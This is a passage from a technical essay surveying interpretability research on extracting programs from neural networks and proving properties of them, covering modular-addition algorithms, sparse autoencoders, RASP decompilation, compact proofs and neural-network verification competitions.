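It works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sums 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Model A used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with all of them when it used six.

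The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The Pizza formula has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a network that uses it should be less sure of its answer when a and b are far apart, as Model A was. With a single circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75% even though it describes the wrong algorithm, so a formula can fit much of a network's output without describing the algorithm the network uses.

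Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention of varying strength. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock algorithm and those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some networks probably mixed the two. However, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The others had placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of those algorithms.

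An automatic extraction tool would therefore have to handle several algorithms even for a task as simple as modular addition. Any of them will do if the aim is only to get a correct program, but knowing the task is not enough to tell what a particular network is doing.

### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar mechanism in models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which each have six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

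They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles at the same time. The circles go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each part:

| Part of the helix | 37 | 48 | 37 + 48 |
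|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Circle of 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| Line | 37 | 48 | 85 |

The last column gives the exact position of 85 on each part. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 100 and the line give the approximate size. All four circles repeat after 100 numbers, so only the line can distinguish 30 from 130. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use circles because a line alone would be too imprecise, much as people write decimal digits instead of reading a sum off a slide rule.

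To test whether the models actually use the helix, they ran a model on one sum, such as 37 + 48, and saved its hidden state for 37. They then ran it on another sum, such as 12 + 48, and replaced the hidden state for 12 with the saved one. If the saved state contains what the model needs, its answer should move towards 85. Finally, they repeated the test with a state rebuilt from the helix alone, which takes only nine numbers to describe.

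At the layer where each worked best, the saved state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The helix's effect was 95% as large as the saved state's for subtracting 23, but only 66% as large for multiplying by 1.5. The models must therefore store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. These tests used only problems that the model answered correctly, so they don't show why GPT-J gets a fifth of its sums wrong.

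Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J in the most detail:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the problem.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into the answer.

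Most of the model contributes little to this. Twenty of its 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of all the heads, and 11 of its 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. With only 1% of the MLP units working normally, the model still completed 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those units with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

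They could not work out how the MLPs carry out step 3, the addition itself. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric formula as the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. They also found weaker evidence for the mechanism in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that it could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in 2024 and concluded that they do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular units. The two accounts may be compatible, since many units that each respond to a simple pattern could together produce the helix for the sum. But the difference matters for extraction, because a short program could express a rotation, while a faithful program for a large collection of rules of thumb would be long.

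The account describes well how the models represent numbers and where they process them, but nobody could run it in place of GPT-J. This hardly matters for addition, because one line of ordinary code already does better than all three models. But Tegmark's plan needs the same kind of analysis to work for abilities that nobody knows how to program, and if the analysis missed the central step there, it would not yield a complete algorithm to turn into code.

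### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

Kantamneni and Tegmark knew what to look for, because numbers have an obvious order and other researchers had already found circular representations. Researchers have no such starting point for most of what a language model has learned. They can't examine one unit at a time either, because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's hidden state. It learns a large dictionary of directions in the hidden state, often many more than the hidden state has numbers, and is trained to rebuild each hidden state by adding up a small number of them. If this works well, each dictionary entry, or feature, corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. By mid-2024, researchers had used the method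 on models with billions of weights. For extraction, such features could serve as a program's variables, although researchers would still have to find the rules that connect them.

Tegmark co-wrote six papers on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and 2025, with mixed results. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's hidden state exactly. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error and found that larger autoencoders rebuilt mostly the same pieces of text poorly as smaller ones did. This suggests that making the autoencoder larger won't remove the error by itself.

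Each dictionary entry is also a single direction, and some concepts don't fit on one. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite an earlier paper in which the group found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The number helix doesn't fit on one direction either. An autoencoder could split a circle into several features, and a reader might not notice that they belong together.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property of a text from a model's hidden states. They used few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data, because features that correspond to real concepts ought to help in these conditions. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to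 a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The study covered only probing, so sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability published in November, lists further problems with sparse autoencoders. Some dictionary entries never activate, others duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features. Someone who used the features as variables in a program might therefore get a different program from the same model each time the autoencoder was retrained.

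### Transformers that are easier to read

Researchers can train a transformer to be readable from the start instead of reverse-engineering an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a small model's weights to be zero during training, which leaves far fewer connections to understand.

They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can produce a particular behaviour on their own. On average, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task. The circuit was therefore necessary for the behaviour as well as sufficient, which is good evidence that they had found the real mechanism.

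*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by trying to explain single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. Weights equal to zero need no explanation, so a large share of the whole model can be interpreted.

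The method is limited because developers of the most capable models would have to adopt it in training, and because the sparse models keep only some of the ability to model language. Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between their hidden states, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicted text well. A researcher could then study a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one.

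A circuit is a diagram of which parts of a network affect which others, not yet a program. It usually applies to inputs of one length and form, whereas a program for copying a list has to work on lists of any length.

### Turning transformers into programs

Most attempts to get programs out of transformers use RASP, a programming language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. One instruction selects which earlier tokens to look at, another combines information from them, and others process each token separately. A tool called Tracr can convert a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Extraction does the reverse, recovering a program from a transformer's weights.

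There are a few ways to make extraction easier. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method that trains a second network to recover RASP programs from the weights that Tracr produces. This is convenient because the right answer is known, but these weights look very different from those from ordinary training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 approach that restricts a transformer during training so that its weights always correspond to a valid program. Zhang and colleagues also start from a transformer designed for extraction.

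Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method is the closest thing to MIPS for transformers, although it comes from other researchers, mostly at Saarland University.

Their method first translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP. Layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state, complicates the translation, so they replace it with a simpler linear version. If the replacement changes nothing, the translated program provably gives exactly the same outputs as the network. But the program is useless to a reader, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer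 transformer became one of 16,201,616 lines.

They then remove every part that has little effect on the answers and, where they can, replace the remaining weight tables with simple operations such as "select the token before this one". For the task of finding the most frequent character, both programs shrank to three lines that calculate each character's share of the input and output the character with the largest share. MIPS, which has no variables for fractions, failed on similar tasks, but transformers compute averages naturally, and this dialect of RASP can represent them.

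The method also worked for brackets nested up to four deep. The program calculates the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are still open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the text if none is. It has only shares, not counts, so it uses the share of the single start marker to represent one bracket.

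Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. A network that still works on the longer inputs has probably learned a general rule. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of random inputs:

| Type of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Programs extracted from them | Networks that did not | Programs extracted from them |
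|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The table counts tasks, using the best network for each one. A network that has memorised special cases or relies on rules of thumb may contain no short program, and Huang and colleagues argue that extraction should then fail. If they are right, the success of extraction from a large model will depend on how much of its ability consists of general rules, however good the tools are. But extraction also failed on five formal languages where the network did generalise, so the tools can be a problem too.

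All of these networks were small, with at most four layers. In a plain-language account of the work, Bakalova (2026) limits the claim to small models and simple tasks.

### Language models as interpreters

Tegmark and Omohundro expected interpretability to speed up once AI did most of the work. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), who worked at MIT but outside Tegmark's group, tried this on models that people use. They showed the language model Claude Sonnet 4 examples of which parts of simple children's stories an attention head attends to. Claude wrote a Python function to predict the same pattern from the text alone, then had one chance to improve it after seeing its best and worst results.

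Hayes and colleagues did this for all 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a version of Llama with three billion weights. It cost about $150, or nine cents per head. This addresses one of the main worries about interpretability, that it takes too much human labour to scale.

The programs were cheap to produce, but they reproduced the models' attention patterns only partly. Hayes and colleagues measured how much each predicted pattern overlapped with the real one, where 100% is a perfect match. They report an average of 69% for GPT-2 in the main text and 61% in the appendix. For TinyLlama, the averages are 74% and 67%. These figures use the best program for each head from the entire collection. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, Claude had written that program for a different head. Many programs capture only a general tendency,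 such as attending mostly to the first word.

They also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the heads that matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16% on average across three of the models. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed about the same until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

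This amounts to much less than rewriting a third of a language model in Python, for two reasons. First, many heads in transformers do very little. On the multiple-choice tests, deleting the same heads worked almost as well as replacing them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Beyond that point, the programs did better than deletion, so some of them do capture something useful. Second, the programs predict only which tokens a head attends to. The model's own weights still determine what information the head copies from those tokens and everything the MLPs do, which in GPT-J included the addition.

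Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models write much better code, so repeating the experiment with one of them would probably improve the overlap. But better code would not extend the method to the MLPs, where researchers have no equally simple picture of what the program should reproduce.

Barez and colleagues discuss automated interpretability as a research direction and the safeguards it needs. It needs them partly because a language model can easily write a plausible explanation that is wrong. Hayes and colleagues could check their explanations by running them inside the model, which is a major advantage of programs over explanations in English. Barez and colleagues treat models that explain themselves as a separate direction and discuss how to validate their reports. Tegmark's 2025 proposal, in which an AI writes out its own knowledge as code, would need this kind of validation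 wherever the code has no complete specification.

### From an imitation to a verified program

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted are short enough to verify, at least in principle. Their sorting program shows what verification would add. At each step, it writes the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one it wrote, so 10, 15, 4, 9 becomes 4, 9, 10, 15. But a program that follows this rule exactly would turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, because after writing the first 2 it looks only for larger numbers. It would fail the second clause of the sorting specification, which counts repeats.

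This does no harm if the lists never contain repeats. Measuring how often the program and the network agree on lists without repeats would not reveal the problem, but trying to prove the program correct would. The person writing the proof would have to fix the program or add to the specification that the numbers must all be different.

A program that only just passes the 90% threshold can give a different output from its network on one input in ten, so a proof about the program would establish little about the network. The attention programs are further from verification, because nobody has a specification for what a particular attention head in Llama ought to do. Some researchers directly prove properties of a network or a circuit inside it, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that those methods also work only on small models so far.

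Researchers in the field largely agree that their methods are not ready for large models. Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 co-authors, including Tegmark and Michaud, write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. They divide the work into taking a network apart, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. The results above have problems at each stage. Sparse autoencoders take a network apart imperfectly, the account of addition lacks a description of its central step, and even a wrong description of a network can match much of its behaviour. More than a year later, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail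 unexpectedly.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the model's training data is too varied. They think it more plausible that a language model contains separate small programs for particular tasks. One example, which researchers have found in real language models, repeats text by finding the last place the current word appeared and predicting whatever came after it. Huang and colleagues' method automatically recovered the same algorithm from a small transformer trained to copy strings, but they have not yet tried to extract such a program from a language model.

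## Proving properties of the network itself

The MIT group's proof for the binary adder covered only the extracted program. Some researchers instead keep the network and prove things about its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro think large language models are too messy for this, but work on small networks shows what such a proof involves and why it gets harder as networks grow.

### A guarantee for the largest of four numbers

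In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. They differed only in their random starting weights and training examples, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

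The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network answers at least 95% of all lists correctly". Each proof combines a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a percentage with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the percentage is never higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a bound for that network, and the number of calculations this takes is a measure of the proof's length. If the researchers have misunderstood how the network works, the program gives a low percentage, but the bound is still true.

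The simplest useful program runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion calculations. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 2^148 calculations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of the mechanism. The researchers examined the weights and found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number attracts about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer. For the list 5, 9, 2, 7, a typical network therefore puts about 92% of its attention on the 9. The order of the list has little effect.

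This structure makes most of the lists redundant. Each number in a list adds its own contribution to the right answer's lead over any given wrong answer. If order is ignored, and before the network scales its attention to add up to 100%, the lead for 9, 5, 2, 7 is exactly halfway between the leads for 9, 5, 5, 7 and 9, 2, 2, 7. A network that gets both of those right must also get the mixed list right, because the scaling can't reverse a lead. The program therefore checks only lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, and assumes the worst possible order for each. That leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

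Other versions are even shorter. The attention a number receives depends mainly on its size, so a program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best-performing type of sub-cubic proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

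The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than a proof that tries every list, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the shortest proofs guarantee almost nothing without techniques that recover part of the loss.

The cubic proof also worked for longer lists. It guaranteed at least 94.1% accuracy for networks trained on lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. Nobody could run the network on all 10^36 lists of twenty numbers, so this is the study's best evidence that understanding a network can make a proof possible.

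### Why small errors add up

The shorter programs lose accuracy largely because they compute the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two worst cases add up to 0. Gross and colleagues partly solved this by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before computing the worst cases. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the proof's length.

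Unexplained errors are harder to deal with. The table that determines how much attention each number receives is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But the network produces the table by multiplying several smaller tables. When the researchers simplified each of those and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

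The real errors look like random noise and mostly cancel. For example, a hundred unrelated errors of up to 0.01 each usually add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can explain why the total never gets that high. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general rule:

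```
error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in this layer
```

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is about 10 after ten layers and about 2.7 million after 28, the number of layers in GPT-J. The actual error might stay small.

### Later compact proofs

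The networks that find the largest number had no MLPs, the part of a transformer that researchers find hardest to explain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied an MLP in a network that adds numbers on a clock face using the Pizza algorithm. They found that each of the MLP's 512 units computes the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve, which the algorithm needs. A program can therefore put an upper limit on the MLP's error by checking how well the rectangles fit, without trying every pair of numbers. The limits it proved ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on which circle of numbers it examined, while the real error was 3% to 5%.

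The analysis also helped explain how these networks handle two numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle, where Pizza works badly. Yip and colleagues found that most units also respond weakly to a second circle that goes round twice as fast, which strengthens the right answer for such pairs.

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations of a network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, and neither explanation alone produced a useful guarantee. A new explanation that combined ideas from both produced a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Checking the guarantee was only three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements,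 so the proof was mainly useful as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs as tests, because an accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simple one gives a shorter proof.

In all of these studies, people had to work out a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single dictionary of features for many layers. On a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the procedure gave a meaningful bound within single MLP layers, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model. One cause is that several features usually act on the same unit. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a unit's input on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but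 made its reconstructions about 20% worse.

Better automation would save labour, but it wouldn't explain why the noise cancels. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has worked on such estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its estimates of the average output were in some cases over 100 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing. The advantage grew for rare events, which is promising for safety because sampling usually misses them. But these networks were untrained, with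 random weights, and the estimates can be wrong, unlike a valid lower bound.

### How verifiers bound a network's outputs

Neural-network verifiers, an older line of research, take a network, a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. They try to prove that the condition holds for every input in those ranges, or to find an input that breaks it. This doesn't require anyone to understand the network's mechanism.

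The unit that sorts two numbers, u = max(0, a − b), can illustrate the main methods. The smaller number is a − u. If a and b each lie between 2.9 and 3.1, the true output is never below 2.9.

| Method | Lowest output it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Track only the range of each value | 2.7 |
| Also track roughly how u depends on a and b | 2.8 |
| Treat a ≥ b and a < b as separate cases | 2.9 |

The first method calculates that u is between 0 and 0.2 and subtracts the largest u from the smallest a. The result is too pessimistic, because u can't be large when a is small. The second method replaces the bend in the function with straight lines above and below it, which keeps some of the connection between u and a. The third method splits the problem into cases, each with a simple linear formula, so the answer is exact.

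Splitting into cases can take a lot of computation, because each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of possible cases. Thirty such units allow about a billion. The best verifiers therefore use linear bounds wherever they can and split only where the bounds are too loose. Transformers are even harder to verify, because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how verifiers put linear bounds around those products too and pass them on to the next layer.

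### What the verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest of the annual contests between these tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in the 2025 report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Some typical problems show the range:

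| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for a given range of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

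The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive, although a deliberately simple tool in the same contest settled 1,551. The second-place verifier settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI can already do much of the programming in this field.

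The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. When only a few pixels can change, most units in a large network stay either on or off, while a small network with wide input ranges may require checking an enormous number of cases. Networks that are easier to verify can also be less useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained for verification labelled 57% of the test images correctly. Its label was provably stable for only 35% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255.

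People also have to trust the verifiers. The competition doesn't yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Several tools, including the winner in one case, gave wrong answers or left out a counterexample. Rounding, which Hatfield-Dodds warned about, is also a problem, and the organisers concede that their rules can't fully resolve cases very close to the limit.

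Work on language models has so far covered parts of small ones, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certified statements about attention in GPT-2's first two layers for small changes to the input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) reports bounds on GPT-2's individual attention heads that are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, a standard method.

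Looser bounds can reflect instability in the network itself, not just the limits of the verifier. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to interpret GPT-2, to bound how far an autoencoder's version of a hidden state could drift from the real one when words were replaced with synonyms. The bound grew in later layers, where attacks also found large real differences. The verifier couldn't track the effects of the synonyms through the whole model, so they had to restart the analysis at each layer. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's help cut the proven gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived the synonyms. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences in which they had replaced a single word, so no verifier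 could prove its predictions stable for those sentences.

### Why stability is not the same as safety

Each of these properties specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output numbers, but "does no harm" specifies neither. A chatbot has to handle any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only feed texts to a model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that analyzes the model's internals can avoid this, but only if someone can describe the texts compactly. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on who reads it and what they do with it, and the model's output numbers don't include that information.

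The competition's closest example of a safety property for language involves a sentence classifier. One of the classifier's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each paraphrase of the question into a point described by 30 numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box containing them as that question. A successful proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and it doesn't ensure that the chatbot then answers honestly.

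A compact proof guarantees only a network's average accuracy across all inputs. If a network that picks the largest of four numbers is guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate, it could still be wrong on almost 800,000 lists, which an attacker could look for.

### Comparing the two routes

The extraction route and the direct route prove different things about different objects:

| | Extracted program | Compact proof | Verifier |
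|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | The program | The network | The network |
| What it can prove | The right answer for every allowed input | A minimum average accuracy | A property of every input in a region |
| Example | Adder from a network with about 33 weights | Transformer with 8,320 weights | Networks with up to 138 million weights, over limited regions |
| What drives the cost | Complexity of the program | Parts of the network nobody can explain | Units that may be on or off |

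Extracting a short program from the network is the difficult step, but if it works, the network's size no longer matters to the proof. A network a thousand times larger that had learned to add the same way would give the same program.

How much computation a direct proof takes depends on the network itself. In the best case, a compact proof needs about as many calculations as there are weights, which would take a modern chip only seconds even for the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1. But with today's understanding, the guarantee would almost certainly be worthless. Gross and colleagues accept this. They describe compact proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding and don't claim to have solved the problem of scaling it. Compact proofs therefore share the main difficulty of extraction, which is that someone has to find out what the network has learned. Verifiers avoid this difficulty but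 prove narrower properties.

The two routes could also support each other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that use verifiers to find a circuit inside a vision model and prove that it agrees with the whole model throughout a region of inputs. A similar proof for an extracted program would show that the program agrees with the original network, at least within that region, which was not proved for the adder.

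## Whether a program can match the network it replaces

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires the extracted program to do the job as well as the network it replaces, which even perfect extraction tools would not guarantee. They argue that the program will match the network, because a network's advantage lies in learning, and a trained network is only a fixed calculation that other software could perform.

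### Tasks with a short exact algorithm

For arithmetic, a program can clearly match the network it replaces. One line of Python adds numbers more accurately than GPT-J, and the programs MIPS produced were often more exact than the networks they came from.

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a 2022 experiment in which Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using only a fraction of the possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. The network had presumably stored the answers at first, but by the end its weights carried out the Clock algorithm.

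Both solutions can become code, but the programs differ greatly in length. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, while the formula `(a + b) % 113` takes 13 characters. With 1,130 numbers instead of 113, the table would grow to about 1.3 million entries and the formula by one character. A network can be turned into a short program only if it has found a rule, or if someone can find one for it.

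### Programs that only store the weights

Anyone can turn any neural network into a program that matches it exactly. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a few hundred lines of Python could do the multiplying and adding, and a file of about 810 gigabytes could hold the 405 billion weights at two bytes each. The program would be as hard to understand as the network.

The argument about learning and running shows that an equally good program exists, but not that it is short or readable. A program that only copies the network's weights doesn't make proofs easier, because proving something about the copy is as hard as proving it about the network.

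The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most data has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to produce it all. Fewer than one in a thousand files of a given length can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the file. Trained weights are not random, so they can probably be shortened somewhat, but no general method can find the shortest program for a given piece of data. A failed search for a short version of a chatbot therefore wouldn't prove that none exists.

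### Recognising images

Programmers tried for decades to write rules for vision and language by hand, and their systems lost to networks trained on data.

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They found in 2020 that a unit responding to dog heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Another unit detects cars from wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, much as a programmer reuses a function.

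A programmer could copy the top level of a network's dog-head detector with a few lines of code that report a dog's head wherever eyes, a snout and fur appear in the right arrangement. Detecting fur is harder, because nobody knows a short formula that picks it out from the colours of pixels in any light and at any distance. The network's own method depends on a large number of weights in earlier layers. An extracted program might be readable at the top level and still need millions of learned numbers to detect the parts.

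Simplifying those numbers is also riskier than it was for the adder, where rounding helped because the trained weights were close to an exact rule. If fur has no exact rule, any simplification may make the program worse. Hayes and colleagues found losses of this kind when they replaced attention heads in language models with Python functions.

### How many skills a language model has

The MIT group has a theory that bears on how long a program for a language model would be. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out to explain why language models improve so regularly as they grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. Researchers measure the overall improvement by the loss, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. The theory makes three assumptions:

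1. What a network learns consists of separate pieces, called quanta. Each is a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the network has either learned it or not.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has the smaller one's skills and some more.
3. Some skills are needed much more often than others, following a power law. The probability that a prediction needs the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive number.

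If each prediction depends on one skill, the loss that remains comes from the skills the network has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives

```
L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)
```

where L_n is the loss of a network with n skills and L_∞ is the loss that no amount of learning could remove. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls in the same way as the network grows.

They first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not that ordinary text has this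 structure.

For ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia language models. The loss of the six smaller models fitted a power law with exponent α = 0.083. They left out the largest model, which did not fit. At that exponent, halving the removable part of the loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many skills.

The same arithmetic would apply to a program assembled from extracted skills. If it contained only the most common 1% of a network's skills, it would predict text about as well as a network a hundred times smaller. To match the full network, it would need all of them. If, for illustration, each skill took 1,000 weights in the network and ten lines in the program, Llama 3.1 would have about 400 million skills and the program about four billion lines.

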